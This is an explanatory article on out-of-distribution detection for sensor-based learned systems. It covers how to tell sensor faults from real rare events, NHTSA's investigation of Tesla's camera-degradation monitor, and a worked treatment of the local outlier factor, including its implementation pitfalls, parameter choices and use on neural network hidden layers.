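# Telling faulty sensor data from genuine rare events in out-of-distribution detection

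## What a flagged input can mean

Many machines act on sensor readings through a learned system, which is software whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to example data rather than from hand-written rules. For example, a car's software finds pedestrians in camera images, and a factory's software predicts from temperature and vibration when a pump will fail. Such a model can be accurate on inputs that resemble its training data and badly wrong on others, and its output may look equally confident in both cases. Engineers therefore often add a runtime monitor, which checks the learned system in service and raises an alarm when an input or output looks unsafe or unfamiliar. Out-of-distribution detection is the part of this monitoring that deals with unfamiliar inputs.

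This kind of alarm does not identify its cause. Suppose a temperature sensor in a forest has given readings between 10 and 25 °C for months and now gives 70. A fire may have reached it, or its battery may be dying. Zhang, Meratnia and Havinga (2010) note in their survey *Outlier Detection Techniques for Wireless Sensor Networks* that erroneous data become much more likely once the battery runs out. The reading is the same in both cases, but it is useful only if it reflects a real fire.

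### Outliers, novelties and out-of-distribution inputs

The oldest word for an unusual reading is "outlier", which comes from statistics. Zhang and colleagues give two classical definitions. Hawkins defines an outlier as an observation so far from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. Barnett and Lewis define it as an observation, or a group of them, that appears inconsistent with the rest of the data. Hawkins's definition is more revealing here because a failing battery and a forest fire are both different mechanisms, so it covers both and gives no way to tell them apart.

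A reading can also be an outlier when none of its values is extreme. Sensors often measure several related quantities, such as temperature, humidity and air pressure. Each may be within its usual range even though the combination does not normally occur.

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data the developers used to train the system. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use "out-of-distribution detection" as an umbrella term that includes outlier, novelty and anomaly detection, reasoning that all of them help to keep an autonomous system safe. Novelty detection scores new inputs against a fixed set of reference data that the engineers take to be normal. Most detectors give each input a number, and the monitor flags an input whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. One such score, the local outlier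 factor, compares how densely data lie around an input and around its neighbours.

All these methods work without a description of what they are looking for. Zhang and colleagues contrast them with event detection, in which the operator supplies a trigger condition or pattern in advance, such as the signature of a fire, and the network compares readings with it. Because an outlier detector has no such condition, it can flag an event that nobody thought of, but it cannot identify what it has flagged.

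A flag also does not mean that the system is unsafe. Hodge and colleagues point out that autonomous systems can operate safely in unknown situations, but the developers can no longer guarantee safety there because they made their safety case for other conditions.

### Faults, events and attacks

Zhang and colleagues trace outliers in sensor data to three sources: noise and errors, events, and malicious attacks. In an attack, an adversary takes over a sensor or its communications and manipulates the data. Attacks are a network security problem with their own intrusion-detection methods, and Zhang and colleagues leave them aside. The discussion below covers only the first two sources.

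A sensor fault is a condition in which the reading misrepresents the quantity the sensor is meant to measure. Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, list nine kinds, five of which recur throughout the literature. If x(t) is the true quantity at time t and r(t) is the reading, a healthy sensor gives r(t) close to x(t).

- Stuck value: the sensor stops responding and repeats one number, so r(t) = c whatever x(t) does.
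- Spike: r(t) jumps away from x(t) for a moment and returns, in Jombo and colleagues' description at regular intervals.
- Offset, or bias: r(t) = x(t) + b, with a constant error b.
- Drift: r(t) = x(t) + b(t), where the error b(t) grows gradually as the sensor departs from its calibration.
- Excess noise: r(t) = x(t) + e(t), where e(t) is a random error whose variance has risen well above its usual level.

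Sensor data can be wrong even when the sensing element works. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. The system then reads a true 20 °C as 20 °F, which is about −7 °C. It makes sense to count this as a sensor fault too, since the model still receives the wrong air temperature.

A rare event is an unusual but real state of the world that the sensor reports correctly. Zhang and colleagues give forest fires, chemical spills and air pollution as examples. In machinery, the typical event is a failure of the machine itself. A maintenance engineer would call an overheating bearing a fault, but it counts as an event here because the temperature reading is correct. Jombo and colleagues call separating sensor faults from genuine machine faults the most significant challenge in their field.

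According to Zhang and colleagues, errors may be frequent and usually appear as arbitrary changes, extremely different from the rest of the data, whereas events are much less likely and tend to last, changing the pattern of the readings over a relatively long period. They also note that a faulty sensor can produce a long run of unusual values, and then it is hard to tell an error from an event using that sensor's history alone. The equations above show why, since a new offset looks like a sudden step in the measured quantity and drift looks like a slow trend in it.

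Saturation, another fault on Jombo and colleagues' list, can also be a sign of a genuine rare event. A sensor saturates when the quantity it measures goes beyond its range, and it can then only return its limit. A pressure gauge that stops at 10 bar reads 10 whether the true pressure is 10 or 40. At 40 bar the reading is wrong, so by the definition this is a fault. But if a strong input caused the saturation, the reading is also fairly good evidence that something extreme has happened. A monitor that discards all saturated readings would lose that evidence.

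### Design conditions and training data

The word "unfamiliar" is ambiguous in a second way, unrelated to broken sensors. The developers of an autonomous system specify the conditions in which it has to work, such as the kinds of road, the amount of rain and the country. Engineers call this specification the operational design domain. The training data are a finite sample that the developers hoped would cover this domain. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the gaps that result, using a traffic-sign detector as their example.

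A car built for the European market is not designed to read Chinese traffic signs, so a Chinese sign lies outside its design domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the domain, but the model may never have learned it. Hodge and colleagues add another kind of gap, within the region the model nominally covers. When developers tune training for the best overall score, the model can fail to learn a particular sign as a result, even though the training data may have been adequate.

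The Chinese sign and the rare European sign may look much alike to a detector that compares inputs with the training data, since both lie far from anything in the reference set, but they call for different conclusions. The Chinese sign means that the car is somewhere its safety case does not cover, so the sensible inference is about the whole situation. The car should be able to handle the rare European sign, because it is where it is meant to be and the developers promised that it would cope there, so the flag exposes a gap in their data. The sign that the model failed to learn despite adequate examples is a worse problem, because a detector that measures only distance from the training data has no basis for flagging it.

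In all these cases the camera works and the sign is real. The distinction between design conditions and training data is therefore separate from the one between fault and event, and a monitor may need to make both. It also shows that rarity depends on the reference data. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and imported to the United Kingdom, where vehicle types, weather and road layout differ from what its designers expected. A monitor could correctly flag much ordinary British traffic as unusual relative to its reference data.

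### Mud on the lens and fog on the road

Two images from a car's camera can both be grey and blurred for different reasons. In one, mud covers part of the lens. In the other, the lens is clean and the car has driven into fog. For most purposes, it is right to call the mud a fault and the fog an event. The reason is less obvious, because the camera itself works in both cases and accurately records the light that reaches its sensor chip.

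Whether mud or fog causes a faulty reading depends on what the camera is meant to measure. If it measures the appearance of the road scene, mud makes the reading false, because the image has a dark patch where the road has none. Fog leaves the reading true, since the scene really does look grey. But if the "sensor" also includes software that estimates the distance to the car ahead, dense fog may make that estimate wrong, and a wrong distance is a faulty reading, whatever the cause. If the camera is instead used to decide when to wash the lens, mud is the event it is meant to detect. The designers of a monitor therefore have to define what each signal measures before they can distinguish faults from events.

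Hodge and colleagues classify blurred camera images as a system fault and more fog than the designers anticipated as an environmental change. Both cause what they call covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x), the probability of each correct label given the input, stays the same. The other main kind, semantic shift, involves a change in the labels, such as a class of object that was absent from the training data. They note that a system may need to handle a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never encountered. Fog is a real state of the world that causes covariate shift, so identifying a shift as covariate does not establish that the sensor is faulty.

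The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving, copes with poor visibility. Its letter to the company, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), defines reduced visibility conditions as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, such as airborne obscurants or light sources that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. The letter separates these from general rain, which wipers may clear, and darkness, which headlights may. This distinction depends on whether the vehicle can clear the problem, rather than on whether the problem is in the sensor or the scene. Mud within reach of a wiper would presumably be grouped with rain, and mud on an exposed lens with no washer would be grouped with fog. This division may well be more useful for deciding what the car should do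 in the next few seconds, but it doesn't settle whether to believe the image.

### False alarms, missed alarms and delay

A monitor's performance can be measured by its false alarms, missed alarms and detection delay. A false alarm is one raised when the condition the monitor looks for is absent. A missed alarm is a fault or event for which the monitor raises no alarm. Detection delay is the time from the start of the fault or event to the first alarm. False and missed alarms are usually given as rates, with false alarms as a share of the cases where the condition was absent and missed alarms as a share of those where it was present. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend that developers state requirements for both together, as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%. The true positive rate is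 100% minus the missed alarm rate.

Whether an alarm is false depends on the condition the monitor is designed to detect. If a monitor flags an image of a fog bank, the alarm is correct if its purpose is to find unfamiliar images, but false if its purpose is to find broken cameras. Error rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both monitors were designed to detect the same condition.

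The Tesla investigation has examples of missed and late alarms on real roads. Full Self-Driving relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced a runtime monitor for impaired camera vision, which it calls a degradation detection system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine. These are preliminary findings about an alleged defect. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to a deeper engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls,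 still hitting police cars*.

Delay needs its own measure, because an alert that comes an instant before impact counts as a detection in a table of rates but is almost useless to the driver. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the time from an obscurity first coming into view to the system recognizing it, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage, from first detection to the driver's alert, and from the alert to disengagement. A monitor can recognize an obscurity soon after it comes into view and still warn the driver too late.

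Missed alarms are also the hardest of the three to count, because they leave no alarm in the log. NHTSA believes limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of the relevant crashes, so the true number may be higher than nine.

### The two confusions

Even when a monitor does well on all three measures, its user can be wrong about what caused a correct alarm. Two such mistakes are harmful, and how harmful depends on what the system does next.

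One mistake is to dismiss a real event as a fault. Zhang and colleagues observe that traditional outlier detection often treats every outlier as an error and discards it, which loses information about events. A later survey, *A Systematic Literature Review on Outlier Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks*, also warns against deleting event data and still lists identifying an outlier's source among the open challenges.

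The other mistake is to act on a fault as if it were real. Jombo and colleagues describe sensor faults that led to erroneous warnings and emergency shutdowns of machinery, and they cite aborted launches of the space shuttles Challenger, Discovery and Columbia, which they attribute to sensor failures. This second mistake is probably better documented, because a needless shutdown happens at a known time and leads to a repair bill, and someone looks for the cause. If a cleaning routine deletes the first reading of a fire, there may be no record left to show that the sensor was right.

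## Computing the local outlier factor

Any score for unusual readings needs a standard for how large a deviation counts as unusual. A half-degree deviation may be remarkable in a laboratory kept at 20 °C, while a two-degree deviation is ordinary outdoors in summer. The local outlier factor (LOF) takes its standard from the data around each reading. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) proposed it as a tool for searching databases, with intended uses including the detection of crime in online trade. LOF gives each point a degree of outlyingness based only on its own neighbourhood, whereas most earlier methods only sorted points into outliers and the rest.

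### The definitions

The computation requires reference data, a distance d(x, o) between two points, and the number of neighbours to use, k. For single temperatures, the distance is the difference in degrees. Breunig and colleagues use these inputs to define four quantities.

1. The k-distance of a point is the distance from that point to its kth nearest neighbour. The point does not count as its own neighbour. Everything within the k-distance belongs to the neighbourhood, so ties can produce more than k neighbours.
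2. The reachability distance from x to a neighbour o is reach(x, o) = max(k-distance(o), d(x, o)).
3. The local reachability density of x is lrd(x) = 1 / (mean of reach(x, o) over the neighbours o of x).
4. The local outlier factor is LOF(x) = (mean of lrd(o) over the neighbours o of x) / lrd(x).

The reachability distance of x from o is the larger of two values: the ordinary distance between them and the k-distance of o, which is the distance from o to its kth nearest neighbour. The k-distance therefore acts as a floor. Without it, two readings that happened to be almost identical would seem to lie in an extremely dense region. The floor smooths out such coincidences, and a larger k smooths more.

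A LOF near 1 means that the data are about as dense around x as around its neighbours. A LOF of 3 means that the data are on average three times as dense around the neighbours as around x. A LOF below 1 means that the data are denser around x than around its neighbours.

### Eight temperatures and two new readings

Suppose the reference data are eight temperatures in °C, four from a closely controlled room and four from a warmer place where the temperature varies more. With k = 2, the reference readings have these values:

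| Reading | Two nearest neighbours | k-distance | Reachability distances to them | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 | 20.1, 20.2 | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2 | 6.67 |
| 20.1 | 20.0, 20.2 | 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1 | 6.67 |
| 20.2 | 20.1, 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2 | 6.67 |
| 20.3 | 20.2, 20.1 | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2 | 6.67 |
| 30 | 32, 34 | 4 | 2, 4 | 0.33 |
| 32 | 30, 34 | 2 | 4, 2 | 0.33 |
| 34 | 32, 36 | 2 | 2, 4 | 0.33 |
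| 36 | 34, 32 | 4 | 2, 4 | 0.33 |

The mean reachability distance is 0.15 throughout the cool group and 3 throughout the warm group, which gives densities of 1/0.15 and 1/3.

Now a reading of 20.8 arrives. Its nearest neighbours are 20.3, at a distance of 0.5, and 20.2, at 0.6. Both distances exceed those neighbours' k-distances, so they remain unchanged. Their mean is 0.55, so the density of the new reading is 1/0.55, or about 1.82. Its LOF is 6.67/1.82, or about 3.67.

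A reading of 38 has 36 and 34 as its neighbours, at distances of 2 and 4. The k-distance of 36 is 4, so the reachability distance to 36 is 4 rather than 2, the same as the distance to 34. The mean is therefore 4 and the density is 0.25. Dividing the neighbours' mean density by this gives an LOF of 0.333/0.25, or about 1.33. So 38 is much less of an outlier than 20.8, although its nearest neighbour is four times as far away as that of 20.8.

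Anyone implementing the method from a secondary source should check which point's k-distance appears in the formula. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Brito, Susto and colleagues, 2021) prints the reachability distance with the k-distance of x instead of the k-distance of o. No neighbour of x is farther away than x's k-distance, so the maximum always equals that k-distance and the smoothing disappears. On the eight temperatures, the altered formula gives 4.5 for 20.8 and 1.5 for 38. The order is unchanged here, but a threshold tuned on one version would not carry over to the other.

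Breunig and colleagues also prove limits on the score. Let a_min and a_max be the smallest and largest reachability distances from x to its neighbours, and let b_min and b_max be the smallest and largest from those neighbours to theirs. Then

a_min / b_max ≤ LOF(x) ≤ a_max / b_min.

For 20.8, the limits are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and 0.6/0.1 = 6. Deep inside an evenly spread cluster, all four distances are nearly equal, so the score is close to 1.

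The limits are loose when the neighbours of x come from groups of different density, and the score can then change abruptly. A reading of 26.1 has 30 and 20.3 as its two nearest neighbours. The density around 20.3 is so high that it dominates the average, and the LOF is about 17, which marks a glaring outlier. If the reading rises by a tenth of a degree to 26.2, its nearest neighbours are 30 and 32, both in the sparse group, and the LOF falls to about 1.6, which marks a mild one. With a larger k, each change of neighbour affects the average less, so the jumps are smaller, but the score of a slowly drifting reading still shouldn't be expected to rise smoothly.

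### Why a single distance limit reverses the order

A simpler detector would flag any reading with too few reference points within a fixed distance. Breunig and colleagues cite the example of Knorr and Ng, who call a point an outlier if at least a given percentage of the data lies farther from it than a given distance.

From nearest to farthest, the eight reference readings are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 9.2, 11.2, 13.2 and 15.2 degrees from 20.8, and 2, 4, 6, 8, 17.7, 17.8, 17.9 and 18 degrees from 38. Each distance from 38 is greater than the distance in the same position for 20.8. Whatever distance limit the engineer picks, 38 therefore never has more reference readings within that limit than 20.8 does, so a rule that flags 20.8 for having too few readings nearby must also flag 38. With a limit of 1 degree, 20.8 has four readings nearby and 38 has none, so the detector would flag only 38.

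Tightening the limit doesn't help. The limit has to be below 0.5 degrees to leave 20.8 without a close neighbour, but then every reading in the warm group looks isolated too, since each is 2 degrees from the next. Breunig and colleagues make the same argument with a drawn example that has a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100 and two outliers, one of them just outside the tight cluster. If the points in the loose cluster are farther from one another than that outlier is from the tight cluster, no choice of percentage and distance flags the outlier without also flagging points in the loose cluster.

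Their trial on the 1998/99 season of the German football league shows the same effect in real data. They computed the LOF of 375 players from games played, goals per game and position. The third-highest LOF, 1.67, was that of Hans-Jörg Butt, a goalkeeper who took his team's penalties and scored seven goals. Seven goals would be unremarkable for a forward, but no other goalkeeper scored any. The evidence is rather informal, because a football expert judged whether the outliers made sense and there were no labels for computing an error rate.

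LOF's ranking is better only if the spread of each group reflects how much the quantity really varies there. The cool group might be tight because a thermostat holds the room steady, and then 20.8 deserves attention. It might also be tight because someone logged all four readings within a minute. In that case the density reflects how the data were collected, and LOF would flag normal temperatures later in the day.

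### Searching a data set and scoring new readings

Breunig and colleagues designed LOF to find outliers inside a data set, where each point is a candidate outlier and a possible neighbour of the others. A runtime monitor instead does novelty detection, comparing new points with fixed reference data. Both uses apply the same formulas but can produce different scores.

Suppose three new readings arrive, 24.0, 24.1 and 24.2. Their nearest neighbours in the fixed reference data are 20.3 and 20.2, and they score between 25 and 26.4. If the engineer instead adds them to the data and searches the enlarged set, they become one another's neighbours, score between about 0.88 and 1.33, and pass as a small, dense cluster. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, likewise distinguishes outliers inside a data set, which cannot form a dense cluster, from novelties,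 which can if the cluster lies where the reference data are sparse. This matters for sensors because both a lasting event and a stuck sensor produce runs of similar readings.

Fixed reference data should be free of outliers. At k = 2, one stray reading of 24 in the reference set would do little harm, but three such readings would give later readings near 24 a dense neighbourhood and make them look ordinary.

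In scikit-learn, LOF looks for outliers within a data set by default and can score new points only if the user turns on the novelty setting. With that setting on, according to the reference page *LocalOutlierFactor*, new readings are never counted as neighbours, so a batch of them cannot make one another look normal. The same page warns against passing the reference data back through the novelty scorer. Each point would count itself as a neighbour at distance zero, which pulls an isolated point's score towards 1.

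The R package dbscan also implements LOF, but its *lof* function returns scores only for the data set it receives. An R user could append each new reading to the reference data and read off the last score, but the new reading would alter its neighbours' densities. Appending 38 to the eight temperatures gives 36 a closer second neighbour, and 38's score falls from 1.33 to 1.25. That change is small, but appending a batch of similar readings could hide an event completely.

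Jorry, Duma and colleagues (2026), in *An unsupervised kernel norm monitoring for fault detection*, used LOF in the novelty mode on a solar power system. They trained it on fault-free operation and tested it on a sensor fault and on partial shading of the panels. LOF was one of three baselines for their proposed kernel method, with an isolation forest and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data. The kernel method reached 99.1% and 98.3% accuracy in the two scenarios, while the best baseline reached 93.5%. Researchers rarely tune a baseline as carefully as their own method, so the gap may overstate the kernel method's advantage.

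### Choosing k

With k = 2, a score is based on only two neighbours and depends heavily on chance. Breunig and colleagues found that on normally distributed data, the spread of LOF values stabilised only once k reached 10. On uniformly distributed data, where no point should be an outlier, some points scored well above 1 when k was below 10. They therefore advise a k of at least 10, and a minimum between 10 and 20 worked well for most of their data sets.

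Group size is another reason to avoid a k that is too small or too large. A group needs more than k members before a nearby point can stand out against it. In the eight temperatures, each group has four members. The reading of 20.8 scores 3.67 at k = 2 and 2.36 at k = 3. At k = 4, each cool reading has only three neighbours in its own group, so its fourth is 30. Every reachability distance in the cool group rises to nearly 10, which makes the half-degree gap negligible, and 20.8 scores exactly 1.

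If k is less than the number of unusual points that lie close together, however, all their neighbours can come from within that group, which makes them look normal. The upper end of the range should therefore be the size of the largest group that the engineer would still regard as outliers. This applies mainly to searches inside a data set, since new readings in the novelty mode don't become neighbours, though it also applies to the reference data in both modes.

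Between these limits, the score does not rise or fall steadily with k. Breunig and colleagues illustrate this with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points. Points in the largest cluster score near 1 at every k from 10 to 50. Points in the cluster of 10 are strong outliers for k between 10 and 35, and those in the cluster of 35 become outliers only from k = 45, when their neighbourhoods begin to include points from the cluster of 500. Because a single k can miss outliers, they recommend computing LOF over a range of k and keeping each point's highest score. An average would dilute a score that is high at only some values of k, and a minimum could erase it.

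Weka's *LOF*, a Java implementation, follows this advice with a default range of 10 to 40. scikit-learn uses a single value, 20 by default, and its manual suggests a larger one, such as 35, when outliers make up more than 10% of the data. Settings do not transfer directly between packages. According to the change log of dbscan (2026), its parameter minPts equals k + 1, so a k of 20 in Python corresponds to a minPts of 21 in R.

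Taking the maximum over a range also makes high scores more common among ordinary readings, because the individual scores are noisy. An engineer who uses the maximum therefore has to set the threshold on scores computed the same way. scikit-learn's default cut-off of 1.5 would flag 20.8 and pass 38, but choosing a threshold for a real monitor is a separate problem.

### Scaling the features

LOF is a ratio of distances, so converting all eight temperatures to Fahrenheit changes none of the scores. Units matter when a reading combines several quantities. The usual distance measure, and scikit-learn's default, is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences.

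Suppose two readings differ by 10 °C in temperature, a large change, and by 100 pascals in air pressure, a trivial one. The distance between them is √(10² + 100²), or about 100.5, and temperature contributes almost nothing to it, so the pressure change hides the temperature change. If the engineer records pressure in hectopascals instead, the same pressure difference is 1 and the distance is about 10.05, nearly all of it from temperature.

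The common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation in the reference data. The monitor has to use the same stored values for new readings, because a standard deviation recomputed on recent data would grow during a fault and shrink the deviation it is meant to detect. However, a supply voltage that hardly ever changes has a tiny standard deviation, so after scaling, its noise counts as much as the daily swing in temperature. Where engineers know how large a change must be to matter physically, dividing by that amount is probably better.

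### Repeated values

Digital sensors round their readings, so exact repeats are common. If a value appears more than k times in the reference data, each copy has at least k neighbours at distance zero. The mean reachability distance is then zero and the density infinite. Breunig and colleagues assume for simplicity that there are no duplicates, but suggest handling them by counting only neighbours at different positions when computing the k-distance.

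Programs handle the problem in different ways. HenriqueProj (2024) explains in *Fix LocalOutlierFactor's output for data with duplicated samples*, a proposed code change, that scikit-learn gives such a point a density of 10¹⁰ instead of infinity. Suppose a thermometer with a resolution of 0.1 °C has recorded 20.0 fifty times, and the next reading is 20.1. With k = 20, all the new reading's neighbours are copies of 20.0. Its own density is 1/0.1, or 10, so its LOF is 10¹⁰/10, or a billion, even though it differs from them by only the smallest step the sensor can report. HenriqueProj first proposed that the program raise k above the number of repeats, but changed this to a warning after review.

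The R package dbscan assigns a LOF of 1 to any point with too many duplicates, on the grounds that a place with so many points is dense enough. This gives 20.0 a score of 1 but doesn't fix the score of 20.1, whose neighbours still have infinite density under the formula.

Deleting duplicates before the computation avoids the division by zero but can discard real information. According to an older RDocumentation page for the same function, repeats may come from rounding different values, in which case they belong in the data. If a thermometer has recorded 20.0 a thousand times and 23.0 once, deletion leaves one copy of each and makes them equally common. Adding a small random amount to each reference reading, no larger than the rounding step, keeps every reading and roughly restores the spread that rounding removed. Engineers should first check that the repeats don't come from a stuck sensor,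 because adding noise to a stuck value would disguise a fault as normal data.

### Many dimensions

Distances become less informative as the number of features grows. If two random readings have m independent, normally distributed features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, their squared distance has a mean of 2m and a standard deviation of 2√(2m). The ratio of standard deviation to mean is therefore √(2/m), which falls from 1 with 2 features to 0.1 with 200. Near and far neighbours then lie at almost the same distance, so local densities become similar and LOF values approach 1.

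A deviation in one feature is also harder to detect when there are many features. Suppose one sensor's reading shifts by five standard deviations. With 2 features, this raises the typical squared distance to a reference reading from 4 to 29, so the distance increases by a factor of about 2.7. With 200 features, the squared distance rises from 400 to 425, and the distance increases by 3%.

This calculation assumes independent features, but real measurements rarely are. The temperatures at twenty points on one engine mostly rise and fall together, so the readings vary in far fewer than twenty ways. Breunig and colleagues applied LOF to 64-dimensional colour histograms of television pictures and found sensible clusters, such as shots of a tennis match, and outliers with scores up to 7. So the number of features alone doesn't determine whether LOF will work. Even when LOF works, its score is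 a single number that doesn't show which feature is responsible. Breunig and colleagues left explaining outliers to later work and noted that a point may be an outlier in only some of its dimensions.

### Memory and time

Nearly all the computation goes into finding neighbours. Breunig and colleagues first store each point's nearest neighbours and their distances, up to the largest k in the range. The size of this table does not depend on the number of features. For a data set of n points, computing the scores from the table takes time proportional to n for each k.

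The time for the neighbour search depends on the number of features. With very few features, a grid can find each point's neighbours in constant time, so the total time for n points grows in proportion to n. With a moderate number, a tree-shaped index takes about n log n time because it lets the program skip distant regions. In very high dimensions, the program has to compare every point with every other, so the time grows as n². In Breunig and colleagues' tests, the index gave almost linear times with 2 and 5 features but performed worse with 10 and 20.

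A deployed monitor can compute the k-distances and densities of the reference data once and store them, two numbers per point. It also has to keep the reference data, because each new reading needs a fresh search for its neighbours. With 100,000 reference points of 512 features each, at 4 bytes per number, the data takes up about 205 megabytes. A search without an index computes about 51 million feature differences per input, which is easy for a desktop computer but too much for a battery-powered sensor node. Keeping a smaller sample of the reference data reduces both memory and computation, but it also leaves fewer examples of rare but normal conditions, which the monitor may then flag.

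### Nearest-neighbour distance and isolation forest

The method most similar to LOF omits the comparison with the neighbours' densities. Brito and colleagues describe its score as the distance from x to its kth nearest neighbour, or the mean or median distance to all k. With k = 2, the kth-neighbour distance is 0.6 for 20.8 and 4 for 38, so this score ranks 38 as more anomalous, as a global limit does. It is better than LOF when the size of a deviation matters in itself, for instance when a machine's risk of damage depends on degrees above normal. It also doesn't divide by a density, so repeated values don't make it extremely large. It needs the same neighbour search as LOF and has the same problems with scaling and high dimensions.

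An isolation forest consists of many random trees, each grown on the reference data or a sample of them, and measures no distances. To grow a tree, the program picks a feature at random, picks a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum, and splits the data there. It then repeats this within each part. A point far from the rest tends to end up alone after a few splits, while a point in a dense region needs many. The score depends on the average number of splits across the trees, and a low average indicates an outlier. For a tree grown from n readings, scikit-learn limits the depth to log₂ n, rounded up, so a tree grown from 256 readings makes at most 8 splits along any path.

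This design avoids several of the difficulties above. Each split uses one feature and falls within that feature's range, so the choice of units doesn't affect the scores. The monitor stores trees instead of reference data, and scoring an input takes a few comparisons per tree. Having many irrelevant features still makes detection harder, because a path with 8 splits among 200 features has only about a 4% chance of using any particular feature.

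An isolation forest also cannot tell how far a reading lies beyond the range of the reference data. Every split value lies between the smallest and largest reference readings, so in the eight-temperature example, 36, 38 and 380 take the same path through every tree and get the same score. LOF gives 380 a score of 115. A monitor that uses an isolation forest and has to notice wildly wrong readings therefore also needs to check that each reading is within the permitted range, which takes little computation.

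## Attaching the detector to a deployed model and setting the threshold

To use LOF or a similar score as a runtime monitor, an engineer has to decide, in this order, which numbers to score, which normal data to store as a reference, and how high a score should raise an alarm. Changing the numbers being scored changes the reference data the detector needs, and changing either one shifts the scores, so the old threshold no longer fits.

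### Scoring raw readings

The simplest monitor passes the readings directly to the detector, as in the example with eight temperatures. It needs no extra processing, and whoever investigates an alarm sees a value in familiar units. With several sensors, each input can hold one reading from each sensor, all taken at the same time, so the detector can also find unusual combinations.

However, a single reading does not show how the signal is changing. Suppose a thermometer sticks at 20.1 °C while the room warms and cools. Each reading is an ordinary temperature with close neighbours in the reference data, so its LOF stays near 1 for as long as the fault lasts. The fault is visible only in the sequence of readings, which has stopped varying.

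Pixel distance between raw images is also a poor measure of how much their content differs. Two photographs of the same empty road, one taken at noon and one at dusk, can be much farther apart than two noon photographs with and without a pedestrian.

### Scoring features of a window

An engineer can instead cut the signal into windows, such as the last minute of readings, and compute a few features of each. The standard deviation within a window falls to zero when a sensor sticks, the slope may reveal drift, and the mix of frequencies may reveal a worn bearing. Long windows average out noise, but they dilute brief faults and delay the alarm. In simulated tests of their own kernel method, Jorry and colleagues found that small faults needed long windows, while large ones were detectable at any length. They tried lengths from 50 to 300 samples, and those between 100 and 200 gave the best balance.

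Alsawadi and Bilal (2021), in *Measuring Novelty in Autonomous Vehicles Motion Using Local Outlier Factor Algorithm*, applied LOF to vehicle motion data from an inertial measurement unit, a sensor that records rotation and acceleration. They used ten quantities: three components of angular velocity, three of linear acceleration and four that describe orientation. They cut the recordings into short overlapping windows, one for each frame of the vehicle's video, and computed the power spectral density of each quantity, which shows how much of its variation occurs at each frequency. LOF compared each window with its 15 nearest neighbours in the reference data.

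The data came from six normal and six abnormal runs. Five normal runs formed the reference data, and the sixth tested how the detector scored normal motion it had not stored. A low score means abnormal motion, and the threshold was set by hand at 0.4. Most reference windows scored between 0.5 and 1, while abnormal windows mostly scored between −1 and 0.3. In one abnormal run the vehicle flipped upside down, and the score dropped to −5.5.

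Half of the frames in the normal test run scored below the threshold, in much the same range as the abnormal runs. Alsawadi and Bilal explain that this run took place in a different environment and with the vehicle programmed differently. LOF therefore correctly detected unfamiliar motion, but its warnings of abnormal behaviour were false alarms. One normal test run is not enough to estimate a false alarm rate, and the good scores of the reference windows are weak evidence because the detector had already stored those windows.

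The choice of sensor also limited what the detector could find. Objects around the vehicle moved differently from run to run, but an inertial sensor does not record them, and most runs of the same kind had similar scores.

Jorry and colleagues also used frequency features, in the solar power study that includes LOF as a baseline. Each recording lasts 10 to 15 seconds, sampled about 100,000 times a second, and the fault starts after seven or eight seconds. The two scenarios are a 20% fault in a feedback sensor on one phase and uneven shading of 10 to 20%. They extracted the strongest frequency components from each window of four electrical signals and recorded each component's peak size, frequency and variance, along with the spread of the remaining signal.

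With k = 15 and features from all four signals, LOF detected every faulty window in both scenarios but also flagged 28.6% of the normal ones. The isolation forest flagged 47.6% of the normal windows and the one-class support vector machine 76.2%, while the proposed kernel method never exceeded 2.3%. LOF still reached about 93.5% accuracy because most of the test windows were faulty. The published rates for the sensor fault are consistent with 42 normal and 142 faulty windows, so LOF raised 12 false alarms. A detector that flagged every window would have reached 77% accuracy on the same data.

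The 28.6% is also imprecise because there were so few normal windows. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 44%, and that assumes the windows are independent, which they aren't because they overlap. When Jorry and colleagues used a single signal, LOF's false alarm rate was 19%, but it missed 4.9% of the shaded windows. Adding the other signals eliminated the missed alarms but raised the false alarm rate.

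### Scoring a network's hidden layers

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into a new list of numbers. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. In an image classifier, the early ones mostly represent edges and textures, and the later ones represent larger patterns that help to separate the classes. Attaching LOF to a hidden layer takes four steps:

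1. Run the trained network on the reference data and store the chosen layer's values for each input.
2. Compute the k-distances and densities of these stored lists.
3. In service, copy the same layer's values each time the network processes an input, and compute their LOF.
4. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

The network does not need retraining, and it already computes the hidden values the detector uses. But a layer can be very large, such as one that produces 64 grids of 56 by 56 values, or 200,704 numbers, for each image. Averaging each grid reduces this to 64 numbers, but the averages no longer show where in the image something unusual appeared.

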